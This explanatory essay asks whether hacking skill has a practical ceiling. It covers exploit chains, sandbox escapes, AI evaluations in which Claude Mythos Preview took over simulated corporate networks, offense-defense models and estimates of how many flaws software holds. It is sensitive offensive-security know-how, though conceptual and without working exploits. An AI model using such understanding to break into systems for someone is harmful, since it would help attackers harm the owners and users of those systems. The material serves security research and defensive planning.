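# Whether hacking skill has a practical ceiling, and whether AI could compromise nearly all software

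## What it would mean for hacking skill to have a ceiling

Hacking means getting a computer system to do something its owner did not allow. An attacker has to understand how the software works, find a flaw in it and exploit that flaw. Hacking skill has a practical ceiling if, past a certain point, called saturation, more skill brings an attacker almost no more success.

The question became more pressing in April 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and decided not to release it to the public. If hacking skill has a ceiling, later and more capable models may add little to the danger. Some people expect a ceiling because they think attackers can already break into almost everything, others because they think the flaws will run out. Both are claims about how much software an attacker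 could compromise, which are harder to state precisely than they seem.

### From one flaw to a whole network

A vulnerability, or flaw for short, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical attack, in which the attacker does reconnaissance, chooses a target, exploits a flaw, and then achieves their goal.

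Suppose an intruder wants a company's customer records. She learns which web browser the staff use and searches it for a flaw. She finds that a malicious page can make the browser write data outside the memory meant for it. If the browser's maker does not know of the flaw, or has not fixed it, the flaw is a zero-day. So far she can do little more than crash the browser. She still needs an exploit, a method or program that uses the flaw to gain something, such as running her own code on the machine.

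Intruders face mitigations, which are protections that make a flaw hard to exploit without removing it. One common mitigation shuffles the locations of code and data in memory, so an intruder who can write to memory does not know what she is overwriting. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, uses this mitigation to explain why attackers combine flaws. A single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory or writing to it, and neither is much use alone. With both, the intruder can read memory to learn where things are and then write to the right place.

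Even then her code sits inside the browser's sandbox, which limits what a program can reach even after an attacker has taken it over. She needs another flaw to get out, and perhaps one more in the operating system to control the whole laptop. A sequence of exploits that each get past one layer of defence is called an exploit chain.

The laptop probably does not hold the customer records. She collects the passwords stored on it, uses them to log in to other machines, and looks for a poorly configured server, until she has administrator rights over the network. She may not need a software flaw for any of these steps. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 methods for stealing an AI model, including bribery, extortion and tampering with a supplier's code.

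Defenders respond by hardening their software, which means fixing flaws, adding mitigations or removing exposed code. A flaw that becomes public usually gets a CVE, which is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a severity rating, from low to critical, for the harm it permits. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can then write an exploit during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are already public and patched but remain on machines nobody has updated.

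### Skill, resources and access

Whether hacking skill has a ceiling depends on what happens when skill rises and everything else stays the same. An intruder may also succeed because of a large budget or a head start. RAND deliberately combines these factors in one scale, grading attackers by expertise, money, staff, infrastructure and the access they already have. That scale is useful to an organisation deciding how much security to buy, but it doesn't separate the effect of skill from the rest.

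Tests of AI models show how hard it is to separate skill from resources. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos Preview simulated networks to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model's results kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and a rough measure of the computing used.) *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend using them. Breunig's point is about resources, so it could hold even if models stopped improving. The same model would still get further with more money behind it, so a ceiling on skill would not put a ceiling on what attacks could achieve.

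Real software poses the same difficulty. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, found that reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations jumped when Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own code with the model. Epoch AI concluded that it could not say how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

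For a ceiling, the relevant skill is the combined skill of the person, the AI model and the harness, which is the program around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its findings. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), long-time security writer Bruce Schneier recalls seven members of the hacker group L0pht who told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Some of that was bravado, but the attacks they had in mind required expertise. "Script kiddies" understood very little and ran tools that other people had written. Schneier argues that AI is widening this gap between what people know and what they can do. He expects the big companies' guardrails to fail in the long run, because people will share open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

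Access is the attacker's starting position. She may have only a server's internet address, or she may have a stolen password, an ordinary user's account, or a machine already inside the company. It also matters whether she has the source code. Bengio and colleagues warn that results from tests where models analyse source code do not reliably carry over to attackers who cannot see it.

### Four things to fix

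The claim that AI could compromise nearly all software systems is neither true nor false until someone specifies which systems it covers, the attacker's budget and initial access, and what counts as compromise. RAND had to make similar choices before asking experts how feasible various attacks were. It defined the victim as an average technology company with only commonly available protections, the attempt as a single operation, and success as a step that directly helps to steal the company's model. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count as success.

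The meaning of "nearly all" depends on which systems are counted and how. An attacker who can exploit a flaw in every major operating system can compromise nearly all products, but perhaps not nearly all machines, because the flaw may be in a feature that most owners have switched off. Weighting systems by importance would give another answer.

An attacker's budget includes the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. The cost of an attack also depends on what the attacker already has. RAND gives the example of an estimate that an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and notes that a state that already maintains such tools pays far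 less than the full cost for each further use.

Whether an AI can compromise a piece of software can depend on the access the attacker starts with. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that turned an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. As of April 2026, this evidence showed that Mythos Preview could take over a Linux computer for an attacker who already had an account on it, but not for an attacker without one.

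"Compromise" can mean different things. The flaw that drew the most attention in April was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. That would be a compromise to a hospital whose server went down, but not to someone who wanted to read the hospital's files.

With these four things fixed, a ceiling can be defined fairly exactly. Let *P*(*s*) be the share of the chosen systems that an attacker of skill *s* can compromise with the chosen budget and starting access. Skill has saturated where increasing *s* barely increases *P*. The curve can flatten close to 1, because attackers can already compromise almost every system, or far below 1, because the remaining systems offer nothing more to exploit. It can also be flat for neglected home routers and steep for up-to-date phones. Because a more skilled attacker needs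 less time for the same job, more skill may still increase *P* on a small budget when it no longer does on a large one.

Test scores are a poor guide to where hacking skill levels off, because every test has a maximum score. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" Anthropic's older benchmarks, which means those benchmarks had become too easy to measure the model's skill.

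AISI made a claim that specified all four things. The target was a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, built to resemble a corporate network. The budget was 100 million tokens, the model started with access to the network, and success meant completing all 32 steps to full takeover. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that these tests could not show for certain how it would perform against well-defended ones. Epoch AI notes that AISI later reported 3 successes in 10 attempts on a second range, which the model had failed to complete in the first round of tests.

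### "Almost any computer on Earth"

Public discussion in April was much less precise. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an episode of The 80,000 Hours Podcast recorded two days after the announcement, Rob Wiblin (2026) said that Anthropic had built an AI that could break into "almost any computer on Earth". Anthropic's claim was narrower. Carlini and colleagues had written that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

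Wiblin later explained his reasoning in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Mythos seemed able to find major zero-days in all the key browsers and operating systems that Anthropic had tried. This looked to him similar to what the top state hacking groups can do, and the model could also speed up their tedious work, such as writing deceptive emails and searching networks for weak points. He reasoned that because those groups can, with effort, break into any normal person's or company's device or network, Mythos could probably do the same, given time, computing and some help from Anthropic's staff, and assuming nobody else had such a model.

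Wiblin no longer stands by his "almost any computer" line. He thought iPhones alone might make it false. Apple designs the iPhone's software to be very hard to attack, and although spyware such as Pegasus does break into iPhones remotely, only the best state-level actors have ever demonstrated that ability, and it has become harder over time. He added that Anthropic had not published enough to confirm that the model could break into fully patched Windows, Mac and Linux machines, including hardened servers. The model might find serious flaws in all of them and still be unable to chain enough together to get in. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's capacity to combine partial exploits into complete attacks concerned them most.

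Wiblin had also not stated his exceptions. He meant "almost any" to exclude networks with no outside connection and the most closely guarded military, intelligence and infrastructure systems. His sentence specified none of the four things described above, so his listeners had to fill them in.

The weakest part of his reasoning is probably the comparison with state groups. Those groups do more than find zero-days. They also have staff, spies, infrastructure and footholds gathered over many years, so a model that matched them at finding flaws would match only one of their skills and would lack their resources and access.

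Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated the model's abilities overall. He still thought AI had become a very big deal for computer security and called for a major response. He argued that the response should depend on the absolute level of ability and the trend, regardless of the size of this jump. He gave little weight to the absence of visible disasters, since guardrails, undetected breaches or slow-moving criminals could each explain it. He also expected AI to make computers much more secure in the end.

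### State teams as the yardstick

The state groups in Wiblin's premise are the best human attackers. RAND's highest category of attacker is the top-priority operation of a leading state institution. RAND describes such an operation as having about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on it and use access built up over decades. Even the most advanced states mount such operations infrequently.

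States routinely hack on a large scale. According to RAND, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. Estimates for North Korea range from about $400 million to $800 million.

Attackers have breached the Iranian nuclear programme, US intelligence agencies and Google. RAND's list of famous victims includes at least one breach that was not the work of a state, that of Microsoft by a group called Lapsus$. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* adds Chinese operations that breached Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies. American intelligence estimates that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of critical infrastructure in the United States.

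It is much harder to establish what these teams cannot break, since failed operations rarely make the news. One hint is that US officials recommended encrypted messaging to Americans after the telecommunications breach. The advice makes sense only if the officials believed that an intruder inside the phone network could not read encrypted messages, although encryption would not help someone whose phone the intruder had also taken over. Another hint is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for AI data centres that could "plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states. This is a design goal and does not show that such a data centre would withstand those operations.

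The public record almost certainly understates what state teams can do. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts agreed far more about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can, and they disagreed particularly over whether any attacker has zero-days available at scale. Human ability is therefore most uncertain among the strongest attackers, where a ceiling on skill would have to show.

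## Two arguments that more hacking skill soon stops mattering

Security researchers disagreed about how many flaws software contains long before AI became good at finding them. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, asked whether the US government should keep the flaws it discovers for its own use or report them so that software makers can fix them. He thought the answer depended on how common flaws are, because each repair takes away something an attacker could have used if flaws are sparse, but changes little if they are plentiful, as he suspected. Dan Geer, a security researcher, wrote in a text in the archive of the Dailydave mailing list that removing one flaw out of six is a clear improvement, but removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value. Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all and publish them.

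The same disagreement now underlies two arguments that hacking skill has a ceiling. The abundance argument is that flaws are so plentiful that any competent attacker already gets in, so more skill gains them little. The exhaustion argument is that flaws are finite and defenders will find them all, so even a better attacker will have nothing left to find.

### The abundance argument

The argument has three premises: almost every system contains many exploitable flaws, an attacker needs only one or a few of them, and a competent attacker can already find that many with an acceptable amount of time and money. If all three are true, a more skilled attacker mostly gets into systems that the competent one could also have entered.

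Jonathan Spring defended a version of the starting premise in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), arguing that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered flaws. Empirical Security, a company that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, writes in its essay *The Knowing Machine* that Spring proved this by connecting it to the halting problem, the mathematical result that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The company adds that AI models have since confirmed the point by finding thousands of new zero-days in some of the most heavily audited code in the world.

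This doesn't fully support the argument. Even if a program always has one more undiscovered flaw, it may have only one, and that one may be too obscure for anyone to find. The halting problem concerns programs in general and can't be used to count the flaws in a particular browser. Thousands of zero-days spread over many programs could still be only a few in each. Empirical Security also has a commercial reason to believe flaws are abundant, since customers most need a ranking when they have too many flaws to fix.

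The premise about cost has older support. Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote the view that "any serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target". But the same passage attributes the price of zero-day exploits more to their value and short supply than to the labour of making them. That fits the abundance argument only if flaws are common and finished exploits are rare. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that an AI agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker to be an effective attacker, because attackers already accept repeated failure and need only a few successes to profit when each attempt is cheap.

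The best evidence concerns ordinary companies. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the supply of trained people and the cost of developing exploits limit the number of cyberattacks, because vulnerable targets are plentiful. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). An intruder may not need a zero-day against a company without these protections. Rob Wiblin goes further and takes as a premise that the top state groups can break into any normal person's or company's network.

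Abundance is much less plausible for the most carefully studied programs. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) suggests that both sides can be right, because flaws can be abundant in software as a whole but sparse in programs like Chrome, where people look for them constantly. Repairs to those programs do improve their security, but the world contains so much code, and it changes so fast, that the repairs don't noticeably reduce the total number of flaws. According to the post, Windows flaws were once so common that American intelligence had no need to pay for them, whereas by 2016 a flaw in an iPhone could earn its finder $1 million.

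### The exhaustion argument

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the most prominent holder of the opposite view. It published *The zero-days are numbered* just after its engineers had used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in their own code. The engineers concede that attackers have had the advantage until now, because defenders must cover every place a browser can be attacked, while an attacker needs only one gap. Browser makers had quietly given up on eliminating exploits and aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste one.

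Mozilla thinks AI changes this because it could close the gap between the flaws that machines can find and those that people can find. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, cover some parts of the code badly. Elite researchers find what those tools miss by reasoning through the source code, but they are few and the work is slow. An attacker can spend months of this work on a single flaw, but a defender can't do the same for every line of code. If AI can do the work of elite researchers, the defender can apply it to all of the code.

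The conclusion that defenders can find everything depends on four claims:

- The flaws in a program like Firefox are finite in number.
- AI can find every kind of flaw that a human can. Mozilla reports that it had found no exception, in category or in complexity.
- No important class of flaws lies beyond human understanding, waiting for a more capable AI. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite researcher could not have found, and it argues that people design such software in modules so that they can reason about whether it is correct.
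- Defenders fix what they find faster than new flaws appear.

Finiteness is the easiest to accept, at least for a fixed version of a program, but it does little to support the argument on its own because a finite number can be very large.

A skill ceiling depends on the claim about human understanding, and the evidence for that claim is weak. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as the best researchers, so it would likely find only flaws that humans could also find, even if stranger ones exist. The argument from modular design is better because it gives a reason why stranger flaws might not exist. But Mozilla itself warns that as AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human comprehension, and the complexity of the flaws could then grow as fast as the ability to find them, or faster.

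*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives conditions under which repeated testing and repair eventually remove every weakness. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics applies to any list of weaknesses. Suppose there are *N* weaknesses, each one that remains has at least a probability ε of being discovered in each round of testing, every discovery leads to a repair that works, and no later change undoes a repair. Then the probability that any weakness remains after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero. To be 95% sure of having repaired 300 flaws, a defender needs at most about 870 rounds if ε is 1%, and at most about 8,700 if ε is 0.1%.

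The hardest flaw sets ε, so the time needed depends much more on how obscure the worst flaws are than on how many there are. If the defender's tools cannot find a certain flaw at all, ε is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Majumdar and Chavan also show that if new weaknesses keep arriving, defenders can eventually repair each one and still have something unrepaired at every moment.

Schneier no longer stresses the abundance of software flaws as he did in 2014. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), he wrote that attackers can never again use a flaw once it is repaired, and that very good AI tools could make code "essentially vulnerability-free", though never perfectly so. He lists as unknown how plentiful flaws are and whether AI will find the subtle ones. He expects AI to clean up the obvious flaws first, leaving subtle ones that would be harder to find and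 more valuable to whoever found them. That prediction counts against a ceiling on useful hacking skill, because only the most skilled attackers would have any flaws left to use.

### The same ceiling at opposite levels of danger

If the abundance argument is right, the curve of success against skill flattens near 100%, so a more capable AI would add little to a danger that is already close to its maximum. If the exhaustion argument is right, the curve flattens near zero once defenders have finished, and even a more capable AI would almost always fail to get in. Hacking skill could therefore have a ceiling whether or not software is safe.

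A simple formula shows how both flat curves arise and what lies between them. Suppose a target has *N* exploitable flaws and an attacker finds each one independently with probability *s*, which represents her skill. She fails only if she misses them all, so her chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*.

| Chance of finding any given flaw (*s*) | Soft target, 300 flaws | Hardened target, 3 flaws |
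|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 95% | about 3% |
| 2% | about 99.8% | about 6% |
| 50% | practically 100% | 87.5% |

On the soft target, an attacker who finds 1% of the flaws does almost as well as one who finds half. On the hardened target, the first attacker almost always fails and the second almost always succeeds. The simplest counter-argument to both ceilings is therefore that a difference in skill that hardly affects the outcome when a program has 300 flaws can decide it once repairs leave only 3. To have a 95% chance of getting in, an attacker needs an *s* of about 1% against the soft target and about 63% against the hardened one.

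Hardening favors large improvements in skill much more than small ones. Raising skill from 1% to 2% adds about five percentage points to an attacker's chances on the soft target and only three on the hardened one, although that doubles their chances there. If repairs bring *N* down to zero, the formula gives every attacker a zero chance of success, and Mozilla is right. The dispute is therefore partly about whether repairs leave three flaws or none.

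### What the independence assumption hides

The formula assumes all flaws are equally hard to find, but defenders remove the easy ones first. Suppose an attacker faces 300 flaws. She has a 1% chance of finding each of 297 of them and a 0.01% chance of finding each of the other three, so her chance of getting in is about 95%. After defenders repair the 297 easier flaws, it falls to about 0.03%, a hundredth of the table's figure for three flaws. Hardening lowers both *N* and *s*, so code that AI has cleaned may be much safer from an average attacker than the number of remaining flaws suggests. Hardening may also widen the gap between average and exceptional attackers.

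Finding different flaws can also depend on the same insight. If all 300 flaws in a program are of one kind, and an attacker has a 1% chance of understanding that kind, her chance of getting in is 1%, rather than the 95% it would be if the flaws were independent. Real programs probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The more flaws depend on shared insights, the weaker the abundance argument is, because the attacker has fewer separate chances to succeed.

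The formula also assumes that one flaw is enough. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four Windows zero-days, and attacks on browsers usually need a chain of flaws too. Skill matters more when an attack must pass several layers of defence, especially if each layer has few flaws. Suppose there are three layers and the attacker needs one flaw in each. With 300 flaws per layer, an attacker with an *s* of 1% still gets through about 86% of the time. With three flaws per layer, the same attacker gets through about one time in 38,000, while an attacker with an *s* of 50% gets through about two times in three.

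### When both sides search harder

Defenders do not stand still while attackers improve, and the same AI models help both. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, analysed what happens when both sides put more into the search. In their analysis an attacker gains a zero-day by discovering a flaw that the defender has not discovered. Let *N* be the number of flaws, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days the attacker acquires is

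*E*[*S*] = min{*N*, *A*} × (*N* − min{*N*, *D*}) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed *N*. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

When both sides increase their investment equally, this first helps the attacker and later the defender. Suppose a program has 300 flaws. If each side finds 30, the attacker ends up with 27 zero-days, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. If each finds 150, the attacker has 75, the most she can get. Beyond that point, the defender finds more and more of the same flaws as the attacker, who is back to 27 when each side finds 270 and has none when each finds all 300. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is much less than half as good as a complete one, because the attacker goes through the gap.

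They show that four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern:

- An attack fails wherever the defender has full coverage. For software, this means that a flaw is useless once the defender has found and fixed it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point of attack.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to be strong at a point the defender has neglected.
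- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and has a real chance if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. Software meets the condition only if the number of flaws is finite and defenders find them faster than programmers add new ones.

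Abundance and exhaustion are the two ends of this process, but the formula supports a skill ceiling only at exhaustion, when the defender has found every flaw. If the defender has missed any, the attacker's expected number of zero-days rises in proportion to her effort until she has found every flaw herself. When the defender has found 297 of 300 flaws, an attacker who finds three can expect 0.03 zero-days, and one who finds 297 can expect about three. Once the defender has found all 300, the attacker can expect none, however much she invests. This differs from Drew Breunig's rule that defenders must spend more than attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, a defender who has found every flaw is safe even from an attacker with ten times the budget, and a defender who has found half of them is not safe just because the attacker has found fewer.

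The formula simplifies by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions did not remove the basic pattern. But they modelled a single round of investment, and only conjectured that several rounds would give the same result.

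The overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find matters a great deal for AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that more overlap favours the defender, and suggested that highly optimised tools might produce more of it than ad hoc human work. If both sides run the same AI model over the same code, and the defender runs it first, few flaws should be left for the attacker. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) suggests instead that the two sides may find different flaws even when the defender spends more, because AI output is partly random. The attacker can also use a flaw at once, while the defender's repairs take time to reach users. Neither work measured the overlap. If it is large, a weaker model becomes useless against code that a stronger one has already checked, and having the best model matters more.

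The analysis also depends on the defender investing in security, and Murphy and Stone point out that many organisations hardly do. They rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install updates late, partly because they have judged, often correctly, that nobody would bother to attack them. Their *D* stays near zero, so an attacker keeps nearly every vulnerability she finds. More investment by both sides may eventually protect Firefox but not these organisations.

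### Whether spending replaces skill

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a better search tool as extra investment, which makes skill and spending interchangeable. A prediction by the security researcher Sean Heelan seems to go further. After an experiment in which AI agents wrote working exploits for a small JavaScript interpreter, he advised people, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, to assume that what a state or criminal group can do will soon be limited by its "token throughput over time" and no longer by the number of hackers it employs. His prediction covered breaking into networks and staying there as well as writing exploits, and he offered it as a possibility to prepare for, not a certainty.

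He says that for a task to work this way, an AI agent must be able to do two things without human help. The first is to search for solutions, which requires a suitable environment, the right tools and enough ability to make sensible choices along the way. The second is to check its solutions quickly and accurately. Exploit writing meets both conditions. If an exploit is supposed to make a program open a network connection that it could never open otherwise, the agent can check it by running it and looking for the connection.

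The argument applies less well to work inside somebody else's network. An agent writing an exploit can fail a thousand times on its own machine and use the version that works. An intruder in a live network may lose all access after one mistake, because the defenders notice. Heelan admits that his experiment provides little evidence about such work. He suggests watching for companies that successfully sell AI agents to run production networks, where a wrong action can also be irreversible. The AISI test that Breunig drew on doesn't settle the question either, because its simulated network had no active defenders.

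Even for finding flaws and writing exploits, it's doubtful that more tokens can make up for a weaker model. In Heelan's favour, his agents kept solving harder problems as he spent more, until his budget ran out. AISI likewise saw no sign of diminishing returns up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $12,500 per attempt with Mythos Preview. But the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, rejects the idea that the side with more computing power must win. Repeated runs of a model take different paths through the code, but eventually they have tried every path the model would treat as meaningful. After that, he argues, the limit is the model's intelligence.

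Sanfilippo's example is the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. To find it, a model must notice a missing check, connect it with a number that can overflow, and see that together they lead the program into a branch it should never reach. He reports that weaker models sometimes flag one of the pieces because it resembles a familiar kind of mistake, without understanding why the combination is dangerous. He believes that no number of runs would change this. A single flaw and his own informal tests can't prove that, but they do show why a correct-sounding report from a weak model may not count as a discovery.

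Both positions can be stated in terms of *q*, the chance that a single run of a model finds a particular flaw. If *q* is 1 in 100, the model needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. At $30 per run, roughly what Heelan's cheaper runs cost, that is $9,000 in the first case and $900,000 in the second. If *q* is zero, no budget is large enough. Heelan's claim applies where *q* is high enough for the necessary runs to be affordable, and Sanfilippo's applies where *q* is zero or so small that it makes no practical difference.

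If Heelan is right, the supply of tokens replaces the number of human experts as the constraint, but this does not put a ceiling on skill. A better model would still find more flaws with the same number of tokens, including some that a weaker model could not find with any number. Human skill also still matters to some extent. As of July 2026, Schneier still thought that AI systems did better in the hands of skilled attackers, although the systems needed less and less guidance.

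The change of bottleneck also matters where more skill adds little. A more skilled attacker would succeed barely more often than a competent one against the neglected companies that Murphy and Stone describe. Those companies have escaped attack mainly because trained attackers are scarce and have better targets. If AI removes that shortage, many more of these companies will face an attempt, and the number of victims can multiply even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

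## How many exploitable flaws software contains, and how many each AI model finds

The number of exploitable flaws left in a program after repairs depends partly on how many it had to begin with. Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, so they estimate the original total from the flaws already found. They can measure how quickly discoveries slow down, or compare what two searchers found in the same code. In 2026, several teams ran many AI models on the same programs, which produced much more of this evidence and showed how much the results depend on the searcher.

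### Estimating from the pace of discovery

Suppose every flaw still in a program is equally likely to turn up in the next hour of searching. Discoveries then come quickly at first and slow down as fewer flaws remain. If the program starts with *a* flaws, and searchers have found *m*(*t*) of them by time *t*, they find new ones at the rate *b*(*a* − *m*(*t*)). The solution of that equation is a reliability growth curve that Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto proposed in 1979:

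*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

The curve levels off at *a*, so *a* is the number of flaws the search would eventually find. The constant *b* is the rate at which searchers find each remaining flaw. If *a* is 300 and *b* is 0.1 per month, they find about 210 flaws in the first year and 63 in the second.

A program with few flaws can look like a program with many until the slowdown in discoveries is well under way. A search starts at 30 discoveries a month whether the program has 300 flaws and *b* is 0.1, or it has 3,000 flaws and *b* is 0.01. After three months, the expected totals are 78 and 89 discoveries, a difference that chance could easily produce.

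Early studies tested whether the rate of discovery falls as people find flaws. Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, examined when flaws in several operating systems became public. He found no clear decline, so he could not show that finding flaws was using up the supply. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline. They traced each flaw reported in OpenBSD, over 7.5 years and fifteen versions, to the version that introduced it. About 62% of the flaws predated the study, and people reported fewer of these old flaws as time passed. The decline was slow, since the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

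The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was in the code for most of the years Ozment and Schechter studied, but their data could not include it because nobody had found it yet. The *a* in the growth curve is therefore the number of flaws that a particular kind of search can find, and it may be larger for a better kind of search.

The curve also assumes a constant amount of searching, but searching increased sharply in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs developers fix in each kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500, mainly because people were using AI to search old code. Many were minor flaws in obscure drivers. Across all software, Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits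 de privilegios en Linux*. If searching grows fast enough, counts will rise even as the last flaws are being found, so these increases do not show that software is getting worse or that the supply of flaws is inexhaustible.

### Estimating from overlap

The other method compares the flaws found by two searchers, and it does not require a constant amount of searching. Suppose one searcher finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 40 flaws are on both lists. The second searcher found 40% of the first one's flaws. If she also found 40% of all the flaws in the program, the program has about 200. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 100 × 80 / 40. The two searchers have found 140 different flaws between them, so about 60 remain.

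This works only if the flaws one searcher finds are a fair sample for testing the other. Usually they are not, because an obvious flaw is likely to be on both lists and a subtle one on neither. Suppose the program really has 300 flaws, but neither searcher can recognise 100 of them. If the searchers find 100 and 80 of the other 200, with 40 in common, the estimate is still 200. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. It can also be too high if the searchers deliberately look in different places.

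Before AI, different people seemed to find mostly different flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits. The flaws these exploits used stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, and outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. This gives some support to the view that flaws are abundant. But people who collect flaws for attacks prefer those that others are unlikely to find, so others would rediscover few of them even if flaws were scarce.

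Searchers may find more of the same flaws now that many of them use similar models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's coding tool Codex flagged patterns matching four of six flaws in dnsmasq, a small networking program, that later received CVE numbers. It also reported that Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers demonstrate exploits for prizes. Five of the six teams entered to attack Firefox then withdrew. Several may have been relying on the same flaw, though contestants can withdraw for other reasons.

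The largest example comes from Linux, where OpenAI used a new model in October 2026 to find 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), ten days later 61 of them had been patched, 43 had patches in preparation, and people were reporting or publicly discussing another 299. If other people had found all 403 of these independently, the overlap method would suggest that they had found about 43% (403 of 948) of all flaws of this kind. The true share is probably smaller, because some of the 403 may have come from OpenAI's own reports, and OpenAI's model and everyone else's probably miss some of the same flaws.

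### Finding known flaws again

The cleanest comparisons between models use known flaws, because the researchers know what there is to find. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws, had been credited with 287 CVEs by July 2026. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, most of whom work for AISLE, tested whether other models could find 95 of these flaws again. The flaws came from eight open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the download tool curl.

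The researchers told each model which files to examine, giving it one to seven files that always included the main faulty one. The files had a median length of 911 lines. For each flaw, a model scored only if it correctly identified the faulty code, the cause, the condition for an attack and the harm. The researchers tested ten models, all small or cheap, and ran each one over the flaws four times with a generated summary of the code and four times without.

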